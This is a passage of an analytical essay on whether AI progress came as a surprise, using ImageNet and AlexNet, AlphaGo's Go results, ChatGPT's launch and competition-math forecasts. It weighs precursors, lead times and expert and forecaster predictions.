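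| Year | Best error rate | Second-best error rate | Winner's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 33.6% | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 31.0% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 26.2% | Deep neural network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 13.0% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 7.3% | Deep neural network |

The second-best team of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011. Without AlexNet, the contest would have shown no progress that year. (The organisers changed some of the categories between years, so small differences don't mean much.)

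AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend, so it doesn't meet AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points. That was nearly four years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet three years ahead. Percentage points are a poor scale, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which put AlexNet four and six years ahead, respectively.

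These figures are very uncertain because the earlier trend consists of only two points. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.4% instead of 25.8%, the earlier rate of improvement would have been 0.8 points a year, and AlexNet's result would have been nearly 13 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the trend before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous".

AlexNet also changed the rate of progress, much as the superconducting ceramics did, which a calculation that stops in 2012 can't show. Between 2010 and 2011, the best error rate fell by about 8.5%. Falling by the same proportion each year, it would have taken about 15 years from 2011 to reach 6.7%, but it took three. The winning program of 2015 got 3.57% wrong, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the best error rate was 2.25%.

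We can't say exactly what expectation AlexNet beat, because there is no well-known registered forecast to compare it with. The best substitute is probably what the other contestants chose to build. The five other teams in 2012 included groups from Oxford, Amsterdam and Tokyo, and their best error rates ranged from 26.2% to 34.5%. Experts who had expected deep neural networks to win by ten percentage points would presumably have entered one. A year later, the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks, and Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point".

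### What earlier neural networks had shown

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image and learns from labelled examples which patterns are useful. In the 1990s, banks were already using convolutional networks developed at Bell Labs to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, the best known of these networks, to 1998, 14 years before AlexNet. Cheque reading was a clear case of niche deployment, but it only required telling ten digits apart, which is much easier than recognising a leopard in long grass.

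More informative precursors came in 2011 from IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory that trained much larger convolutional networks on graphics chips designed for video games. In January, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard tests, of handwritten digits, toys and tiny photographs. Later that year, the laboratory won a contest for recognising traffic signs with an error rate of 0.56%. People got 1.19% of the same signs wrong, and the best method without neural networks made about six times as many errors as the winner.

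These figures come from *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the laboratory's leaders. He has an interest in showing that his group was first, but outside organisers ran the contest. The traffic-sign result was also not an isolated success, as he counts eight international pattern-recognition contests that his team won between 2009 and 2012 in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

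The last major precursor came in February 2012, about eight months before the ImageNet result. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the answers of several networks and set records on every test they tried. They cut the error rate from about 10% to 6.5% on Chinese handwriting and from 18.5% to 11.2% on a set of small colour photographs.

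These results left open whether the method would work on large, varied photographs. The traffic-sign images came with the sign's location marked, so the researchers could crop out everything else and shrink the sign to 48 by 48 pixels. Schmidhuber concedes that the domain "is highly restricted". The colour photographs were more varied, but they measured 32 by 32 pixels and showed only ten kinds of object. Even there, the networks misclassified about one image in nine.

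People interested in photographs probably paid less attention to the Chinese handwriting test than it deserved. It had 3,755 characters and more than 900,000 training images, so it was about as large as ImageNet and had almost four times as many categories. The number of categories and the amount of data were therefore no longer serious obstacles. The remaining doubt was whether image recognition could handle the greater variety in photographs, since two examples of the same character on a plain background look much more alike than two photographed dogs do.

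With hindsight, AlexNet looks a little like the Atlantic flight, with computing power in place of range. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s and that graphics chips made their programs another 50 to 100 times faster, for a combined speedup of at least three million times. Without graphics chips, training on the Chinese characters would have taken more than a year. Anyone could follow the growth in computing power, and the researchers had reported in print that their networks worked best when they were big and deep.

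But nobody knew how much computing power it would take to recognise ordinary photographs, or whether any amount would be enough. Anyone who saw the 2011 results had more than a year's notice that a large convolutional network was worth trying on ImageNet, but those results fell well short of justifying a prediction that it would win by almost ten points.

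## AlphaGo and professional Go, 2014–2016

Two years after AlexNet, researchers tried the same kind of neural network on Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround the most territory. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but no program could yet beat a professional Go player on equal terms. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

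Go's ranking system gives a fairly good record of how programs had improved until then. Amateurs climb from 30 kyu (beginner) to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. When players of different strengths meet, the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board, about one for each amateur rank of difference.

### What people expected

The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. After a match in 2014, a *Wired* reporter asked him when a machine would beat a top professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. *Wired* published his answer on May 12, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014), less than two years before the Lee match.

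People then usually described AlphaGo as ten years ahead of expectations. In the *Nature* paper that introduced the program, Silver (2016) and his co-authors called beating a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* repeated the figure shortly before the Lee match. But Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, knew of no careful survey behind it, and some people had expected the win much sooner.

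In 2007, Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had also predicted that programs would overtake people at Go in about ten years. *Wired* mentioned this as a reason to be wary of such estimates, but Hsu turned out to be nearly right. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted that this would happen in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. His estimate deserves less weight because Brundage reported it only after AlphaGo's first win became public.

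The most formal forecast is a question on the prediction site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), which opened on December 22, 2015. Users at first put the chance at roughly 20–30%, but had raised it to 90% by the time the question closed. In between, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional two months before the question opened. The early forecasts may have been reasonable, since the question covered only 2016, but DeepMind's staff would have given a very different answer.

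### How Go programs improved

A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, partly by adding up the values of the pieces. As IEEE Spectrum (2014) explained, this approach also worked for checkers and Othello, but not for Go. Clark and Storkey (2014) give two reasons in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. A Go player has 361 possible first moves and still has hundreds until late in the game, compared with about fifty in chess. Counting the stones also reveals little about who is winning.

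Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up in 2006, let programs choose moves without a good way to score positions. To judge a move, a program plays out many quick, partly random games from that point and counts how many it wins. It then spends more time on the moves that are doing best.

This method also made computing power useful. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors had hardly helped Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. With tree search, a programmer could divide the simulated games among many processors. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which predates AlphaGo, reports that each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. With those extra points,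 a program would beat the same program on half the hardware about 65% of the time. So from 2006, anyone willing to pay for more processors could make a program somewhat stronger, although each doubling added less than the last.

By 2012 and 2013, programs were beating professionals with a four-stone handicap. Computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur and counts a four-stone handicap as a difference of three and a half stones in strength. By that measure, a program that beat a 9-dan professional with this handicap was playing at about 5.5 dan. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that programs had been gaining about a stone a year. At that rate, programs would equal 9-dan professionals in about 2016, counting from a win in 2012, or about 2017, counting from a win in 2013.

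The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and, at that rate, might beat the world champion in about a decade. It is hard to see how he got ten years from these numbers, but he may have counted each professional dan as a full grade. On computer-go.info's scale, a professional dan is worth only a third of a stone, so 1 dan and 9 dan professionals are less than three stones apart. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also notes that the top ratings seem closer together than the lower ones. Programs had taken decades to get through the amateur grades, which made it easy to assume the professional grades would take as long.

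There was some reason for pessimism in 2014, though. Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda that year, but Rowland (2014) points out in *Computers stopped by Go?* that it needed a four-stone handicap and made some embarrassing moves. Programs had needed the same handicap two years earlier. Restarting the calculation from the Yoda game moves the projected date of equality to about the end of 2017.

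### The papers of December 2014

In December 2014, two groups independently reported that they had trained neural networks to predict expert Go players' moves. Clark and Storkey worked at the University of Edinburgh. Maddison, Huang and colleagues, who were mostly from DeepMind and another Google laboratory, reported their results in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). For a given position, each network assigned a probability to every point on the board and played the most likely move without looking ahead.

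| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the network | 8 | 12 |
| Expert moves predicted correctly | 41% (professional games), 44% (games on an online server) | 55% (games on the same server) |
| Wins against GNU Go, a program without Monte Carlo search | 85–91% | 97% |
| Wins against a tree-search program | 12–14% (Fuego) | 47% (Pachi, with 10,000 simulated games per move) |
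| Training hardware | One graphics chip for about four days | 50 graphics chips |

Earlier programs had predicted up to about 41% of moves on the server games but played badly. Clark and Storkey estimated that their network played at 4–5 kyu, a level that normally takes a person years to reach. Maddison and colleagues' network predicted moves about as well as a 6-dan amateur, who got 52% right. It still played at an amateur level, and it won only 11% of its games against Pachi when Pachi could simulate 100,000 games per move.

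Playing strength rose much faster than accuracy at predicting moves. In Maddison and colleagues' tests, a small three-layer network predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while a wider one predicted 48% and won 62%. Someone who followed only the prediction scores would have underestimated how quickly these networks were getting better at playing Go.

Clark and Storkey thought larger networks would probably do better, and they called combining a network with tree search the "most obvious next step". They thought such a program had a good chance of surpassing existing ones. Maddison and colleagues had already built a first version, which beat their network playing alone in 87% of games. They also reported that their network had room to improve and that their overall goal was to build a strong Go program. Google had bought DeepMind earlier that year, so an outsider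 could see the method, some of its results and a rich company that intended to pursue it.

But neither paper showed that this approach would produce a program of professional strength. The networks were trained to copy human players, which might have limited them to roughly those players' level. They also did not estimate who was winning, so the search still had to use simulated games to do that. And outsiders could not know how much Google would spend.

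### The private win and the public one

AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of network. A policy network suggested moves, as in the 2014 papers, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games and then on games against itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. They also played five informal games with less time per move, and Fan won two of them. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Fan Hui*, DeepMind did not disclose the match until January 27, 2016, when its paper came out.

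Outsiders had some more warning in those three months. Facebook's program darkforest, which also used a neural network, reached a solid 5 dan on the main online server, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks.

The lead time depends on which event counts as the surprise, the announcement about Fan Hui or the defeat of Lee Sedol.

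| Precursor | When it became public | Lead time to the Fan Hui announcement | Lead time to the Lee match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | About 10 years | About 10 years |
| Four-stone wins over professionals | 2012–2013 | About 3–4 years | About 3–4 years |
| Neural networks that predict expert moves | December 2014 | 13 months | 15 months |
| Win over Fan Hui | January 27, 2016 | None | 6 weeks |

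The clearest warning before the Lee match was the Fan Hui result, which DeepMind's staff knew about five months ahead. They kept it secret, so everyone else learned of it about three and a half months later than they did. The 2014 papers gave the public earlier notice but were much weaker evidence.

Even AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui left doubt about whether it could beat Lee. Fan and Lee were seven professional grades apart, or about 2.3 stones on computer-go.info's scale. Improving at a stone a year, AlphaGo would have needed more than two years to close that gap, and it had five months. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* thought Lee might still win. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, one person guessed that AlphaGo would not improve enough to win "the match, let alone a single game".

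On the eve of the match, the combined forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Since its victory was already the likelier outcome, if any event far exceeded public forecasts, it was the announcement in January.

A superforecaster on Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chances at 8% in February. Another user asked whether he would bet on Lee at odds that would be profitable on average if AlphaGo's chance was below 40%. He agreed that it would be an obvious bet but said he wouldn't make it, explaining that the 8% was partly "playing the game" of the site. A registered forecast can thus differ from what the forecaster believes. Opinion later swung too far the other way. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%, and Lee won one.

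### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, misread the *Nature* paper's remark about when people had expected the win as meaning that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. Yamashita's extrapolation had put the win a year earlier than it happened.

In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to measure the jump. The best programs had reached about 4–5 amateur dan in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui roughly four years later was four or five stones stronger, by DeepMind's figures. That is close to the earlier rate of a stone a year, and Christiano attributed one of the stones gained to greater computing power during play.

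AlphaGo's successors are harder to fit to the trend. DeepMind rated the strongest, which Christiano calls AlphaZero, about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from hardware, and ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano began the conversation by guessing that the jump was five years ahead of the trend and ended it at about ten. A ten-year jump would barely count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, and most of it came after AlphaGo had reached Lee's level.

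Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find some measure, such as handicap stones, on which past progress looked smooth. Christiano replied that the graph he was using had come out before AlphaGo, which is a good answer to that charge. But Yudkowsky also questioned whether the earlier programs had been as strong as 5 dan in general or only under particular conditions, such as fast games. AlphaGo's jump would be larger if those programs were usually weaker than 5 dan.

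*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes another objection, from the blogger Gwern Branwen. He argued that progress with tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo, and that programs that used only tree search still could not approach human champions in 2021. The unchanged four-stone handicap supports him. On this view, the trend continued only because somebody found a new method, which the trend itself did not guarantee.

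Brundage also thought the trend was a poor guide, because AlphaGo had more hardware, data and effort behind it than earlier programs. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) summarises his argument that AlphaGo was less surprising after accounting for these differences. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. It used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui, while programs at an event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 depending on its hardware. At DeepMind's rate of 230 points to a stone, that range is at least three and a half stones, or three and a half years of progress at the old pace of one stone a year.

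The past trend showed what small teams could do with modest machines. A forecaster could have allowed for a larger effort by making one forecast with it and one without, then weighting them by how likely the effort was. If someone in January 2015 thought there was a 50% chance that Google would make a serious attempt, and a 50% chance that such an attempt would beat a top professional by the end of 2016, those estimates would have justified a forecast of 25% even if the small teams had no chance.

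This argument is easy to abuse, because after almost any surprise somebody can point to the money spent and say the trend should have been adjusted for it. In this case, some of the effort was visible beforehand. DeepMind had published its goal, and Brundage reports that game-AI experts had agreed about a year earlier that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress. But the size of the team and the amount of computing power became public only with the result. Forecasters who adjusted the trend for the visible effort could have thought an early win quite possible, but could not have predicted its date.

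Christiano thinks AlphaGo could advance so far because there had been "extremely little investment" in Go, and he expects fewer such jumps in fields where companies already spend heavily. Yudkowsky accepts that AlphaGo had many technical precursors but argues, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that they did not appear as smooth progress on a graph of Go performance. Both could be right about Go, since the methods were familiar and the performance of publicly known programs still jumped when a large company combined them.

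The data are too rough to settle whether AlphaGo reached Lee's level on trend or two years ahead of it. The programs ran on very different hardware, the human ratings came from several systems, and there were few games against professionals. But the data are good enough to rule out a ten-year jump in 2016. At the trend of one stone a year, programs on course to match top professionals in 2026 would have needed about twelve handicap stones to beat one in 2014, but the actual programs needed four.

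## ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and anyone could use it for free. The rush of users surprised the company's own staff. Use clearly jumped, but it is less clear that capability did too. Perhaps language models could already do most of what impressed people, and ChatGPT gave many more people access to those abilities.

### What researchers expected that summer

The best record of expectations is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran from June 12 to August 3 and closed four months before the launch. The 738 respondents, only 17% of those invited, had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their answers included estimates of when AI would be able to do various tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with those from a similar 2016 survey, and with the year in which, as best he could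 tell, AI first did each task.

| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer easily searchable but open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |

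Alexander says ChatGPT was the first AI to do five of the tasks in the survey. The researchers had expected it to take between four and ten years before AI could do those five.

Some of these verdicts look generous. The expert in the second row has internet access, and OpenAI (2022) warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The history essay is a safer example, though the researchers' forecast for it was off by only about two years.

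The researchers surveyed in 2022 may have been more wrong about the present than about the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 repeat of the survey, which told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. If the 2022 respondents understood "feasible" the same way, they should have said that everything ChatGPT was about to do was already feasible. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done in public. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but their median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

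The 2022 group did worse on the essay than the 2016 group, which had predicted the date exactly, years before any model could write one and with much less evidence. Alexander suspects that researchers partly pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, and give the same number whenever they are asked. The typical expected date moved back by three years in the six years between surveys. Many respondents worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought much about essays or looked at the early signs of progress on them.

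### What outsiders could have seen

The most important precursor was GPT-3, a language model, or program that predicts how a text will continue, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The next month, OpenAI began letting selected developers use GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other software send text to the model and get a continuation back. *Generation Text*, an article on testers' reactions, reported that they soon had it writing business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code, and predicted a paid version within about two months. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list, so people in most countries could sign up and use GPT-3 themselves.

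By early 2021, there had been a direct test of the history essay. The Next Web's *Who writes better essays* (2021) describes how the education site EduRef had professors mark anonymous papers by GPT-3 and by students and recent graduates. GPT-3 got a B-minus for an essay on American exceptionalism, while the human writers got a B and a C+. It also got a B-minus in law and a C in research methods, and failed creative writing. The test was small, and EduRef's project manager picked the better of two attempts at most assignments and lightly cut the text for length and repetition. A B-minus isn't a high grade, but the graders were college professors, and the milestone only required an essay good enough for high school. The researchers who predicted that milestone for 2025 were surveyed about 16 months after this result came out.

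By then, some students were using language models for schoolwork. Vice's *Students Are Using AI to Write Their Papers, Because Of Course*, published in October 2022, quotes one who had used OpenAI's model the previous spring, as a high-school senior, to write an entire essay on world affairs. The essay lost points for citing no outside sources, but the student found that plagiarism checkers didn't flag the text. A first-year biochemistry student reported getting an A for answers the model had written. Education Week (2022) published advice to school districts about GPT-3 in August, the month the survey closed.

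GPT-3 was awkward to use, though, as the EduRef test shows. Because the model continues a text, it often responded to an assignment by writing a longer version of the assignment. The project manager could not get a story from it until he supplied the words "Once upon a time". People who knew such tricks got much better results.

OpenAI's main answer to this problem was InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. With InstructGPT, a user could simply ask for a story. OpenAI first trained a model on examples of people following instructions. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict these rankings. OpenAI then adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

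Other companies had been working on chatbots before ChatGPT. In May 2021, Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model for dialogue, by having it speak as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane, but did not let the public try it. In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online, free to anyone in the United States, and in September the startup Character.AI opened a site where people could talk to invented characters.

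| Precursor | When it became public | Lead time to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | 30 months |
| GPT-3 essay with a B-minus | February 2021 | 21 months |
| LaMDA demonstration | May 2021 | 18 months |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 10 months |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Just under 4 months |

By the autumn of 2022, an outsider could have found each of ChatGPT's main ingredients somewhere: a model that wrote well, training on human preferences, conversation, and a free website. But earlier chatbots gave no obvious reason to expect a hit. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he "knew the odds were stacked against us". BlenderBot was also free and had a chat window, but it attracted a far smaller audience, so the interface and price were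 probably not enough by themselves to make ChatGPT a hit.

### Products built on the same models

Several products had already turned these models into businesses. The first to find a large audience was AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types any action and the model writes what happens next. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the game launched in December 2019 using GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and got early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. By that August it had more than a million monthly users, its creator told Publishers Weekly (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, 2020). The following February, *Latitude raises $3.3 million for its AI platform* (GamesIndustry.biz) put the figure at 1.5 million. For a while, the game was one of the only ways for a novice to try GPT-3, as *AI Dungeon Maker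 Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming* (TechBuzz News) noted.

OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it generated 4.5 billion words a day, enough for 15 million answers of 300 words each. Most of the people reading those words were using another company's search box or support page and had little reason to know that GPT-3 had generated them.

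The most visible revenue came from marketing copy. The struggling startup later renamed Jasper began exploring GPT-3 in October 2020, and by January 2021 it was selling a tool for writing Facebook and Google advertisements. It reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue that year, according to Contrary Research. Sacra's *Jasper* estimates that a smaller rival, Copy.ai, went from $2 million to $10 million in 14 months. Six weeks before ChatGPT came out, Jasper announced a new investment in *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B* (Rogenmoser, 2022). The news report *AI content platform Jasper raises $125M at a $1.7B valuation* gives a higher valuation and says Jasper had over 70,000 customers and expected $90 million in revenue for 2022.

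Programmers had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. GitHub opened a preview in June 2021 and a year later began charging $10 a month. The tasks that researchers in the survey still expected AI to achieve in 2025 included writing a simple Python program, although a product that could do this was already available by subscription when they answered.

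These niche deployments left little doubt that language models could produce text and code that people would pay for, but they were a poor guide to the size of the market. Jasper took 21 months to reach 70,000 customers, while ChatGPT had a million users after five days.

### What was new on November 30

ChatGPT used an existing model from the GPT-3.5 series, an updated version of GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI trained it further with the same method it had used for InstructGPT, but added conversations. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of these dialogues, and OpenAI mixed in the older InstructGPT examples after converting them to dialogues. The resulting model could handle follow-up questions and admit mistakes. OpenAI then put it on a free website with a text box.

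The people who built ChatGPT said that little else had changed. John Schulman told Heaven that on standard benchmarks the models' raw abilities "don't actually differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* LeCun worked for a competitor whose own chatbot had just been outshone, but Fortune (2023) found that AI researchers generally agreed with him.

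ChatGPT was trained somewhat differently from the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had already offered on its API. The earlier model was trained with a simpler method, imitating human-written answers and the best-rated answers of other models. A version trained with full reinforcement learning from human feedback came out only in the same week as ChatGPT, according to an analysis quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. So an outsider could have tried GPT-3.5 months earlier, but not with the training that ChatGPT had. Fedus also said that the conversational data helped a lot.

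Benchmarks would tend to miss this kind of improvement, because the researchers who run them already know how to phrase questions for a language model. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a person's questions when they are phrased well. An expert who phrases 95% of them well gets good answers to 57%, and a newcomer who phrases 20% well gets good answers to 12%. If training on conversation then enables the model to interpret 90% of the newcomer's questions correctly, the newcomer gets good answers to 54%, four and a half times as many as before, even though the model has gained no knowledge. The expert can gain at most three percentage points.

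These numbers are invented, but they may explain why OpenAI's staff and the public reacted so differently to ChatGPT. It was a modest improvement for someone who had used GPT-3 every day, but it gave most other people their first look at the many things language models had learned to do since 2020. The best score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had risen from 44% to 68% by June 2022, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Most of the jump in capability had therefore happened before the jump in access, with little public attention.

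### Specialists were surprised too

ChatGPT surprised many specialists, which suggests it was more than a jump in access, since people who already had access should have taken that calmly. Planned Obsolescence quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, telling a Senate committee that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, said the progress had caught him completely off guard.

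Both men were speaking in mid-2023, though, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. Bengio spoke of "systems like ChatGPT", and Hofstadter described a series of advances that included translation and poetry. Their remarks don't show what they would have said in December 2022 about a chatbot built on GPT-3.5.

The surveys have the same problem but are harder to dismiss. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, the date for a 50% chance moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from more conferences in 2023 but found that this made no notable difference. GPT-4 presumably accounts for some of the shift, but researchers had already had two years to change their minds in response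 to GPT-3 and apparently hadn't. Like the public, many of them may not have recognized what these models could do until they could try one in a free chat window, since someone who works on robot arms had no special reason to open an OpenAI account.

GPT-4 is better evidence of a jump in capability than ChatGPT, because anyone could have used ChatGPT for more than three months before GPT-4 came out. The interface was already familiar, and paying customers, who got GPT-4 first, used it through the same website. According to Planned Obsolescence, many researchers who had used the free version were still surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason. This is based on private conversations one of the article's writers had while making research grants, so it doesn't show how common the reaction was.

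But GPT-4 was much better. In a test of seven essays for Harvard courses, its lowest grade was a B-minus, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 passes first Harvard semester in humanities and social sciences experiment*. A B-minus had been GPT-3's highest grade in the EduRef test two years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the assignments and markers were different. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the people marvelling at ChatGPT that December were using a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Outsiders could guess that a successor existed, but they could not test it.

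### How much of the surprise was avoidable

An attentive outsider could have avoided most of the surprise about what ChatGPT could do. Someone who had read about the EduRef essays and spent an afternoon using InstructGPT would not have predicted that AI was three years away from writing a competent high-school essay, and would probably have expected several of the survey's other tasks much sooner too. Practical Ethics' *It has become possible to use cutting-edge AI language models to generate* (2022) explained in December that a model could write convincing school essays, two months after Vice had interviewed students who were handing in such essays.

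The number of users was much harder to foresee, even for insiders. Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account Willison (2023) quotes. The company did have some private evidence of demand. About 10% of its test group used the chatbot every day, as Fedus recalled to The Verge (2024), and two startup founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. But the testers were a small group of friends and early enthusiasts, so their use was weak evidence of demand among the general public.

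A public precedent could have improved the staff's guesses a little. When AI Dungeon's creator released his second version in 2019, 100,000 people played it within a week, according to TechBuzz News. It ran on a much weaker model, offered only one kind of entertainment, and came as Python code. Anyone who remembered this might have treated 100,000 users in a week as a cautious estimate for ChatGPT instead of the most optimistic one. It would still have been hard to predict a million users in five days from this, let alone 100 million, which took a month according to WIPO and about two by the more usual estimate. Months after the launch, Leike said the team still didn't understand what was driving the growth.

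Outsiders also could not have known the launch date. According to The Verge, Schulman made the final decision to launch with two weeks of November left. In the autumn of 2022, the precursors supported at most a forecast that some company would soon offer the public a chatbot able to write a passable essay, and that it might become popular. A forecaster who said that would have been right about the technology but probably still astonished by the chatbot's popularity the following January.

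## Competition mathematics, 2021–2025

Most predictions about language models before ChatGPT were survey answers about loosely worded tasks, but for competition mathematics, forecasters gave exact numbers with deadlines and had money at stake. We can therefore check how far off they were and what they could have read at the time.

### The MATH test and the 2021 contest

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school contests. Each problem has a final answer that a computer can check. The best language model they tried got 6.9% right. They gave 20 problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

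Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Extending that trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to reach 40%. GPT-3 has fewer than 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. They concluded that larger models would not be enough and that new methods would be necessary. Getting the models to write out a solution before answering made them less accurate. Clark (2021) called the test "unbeatable" in the headline of *Import AI 240*, though he had seen models beat so many other tests that he may have been half joking.

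In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best published score on four tests for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their predictions for the first deadline:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
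| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

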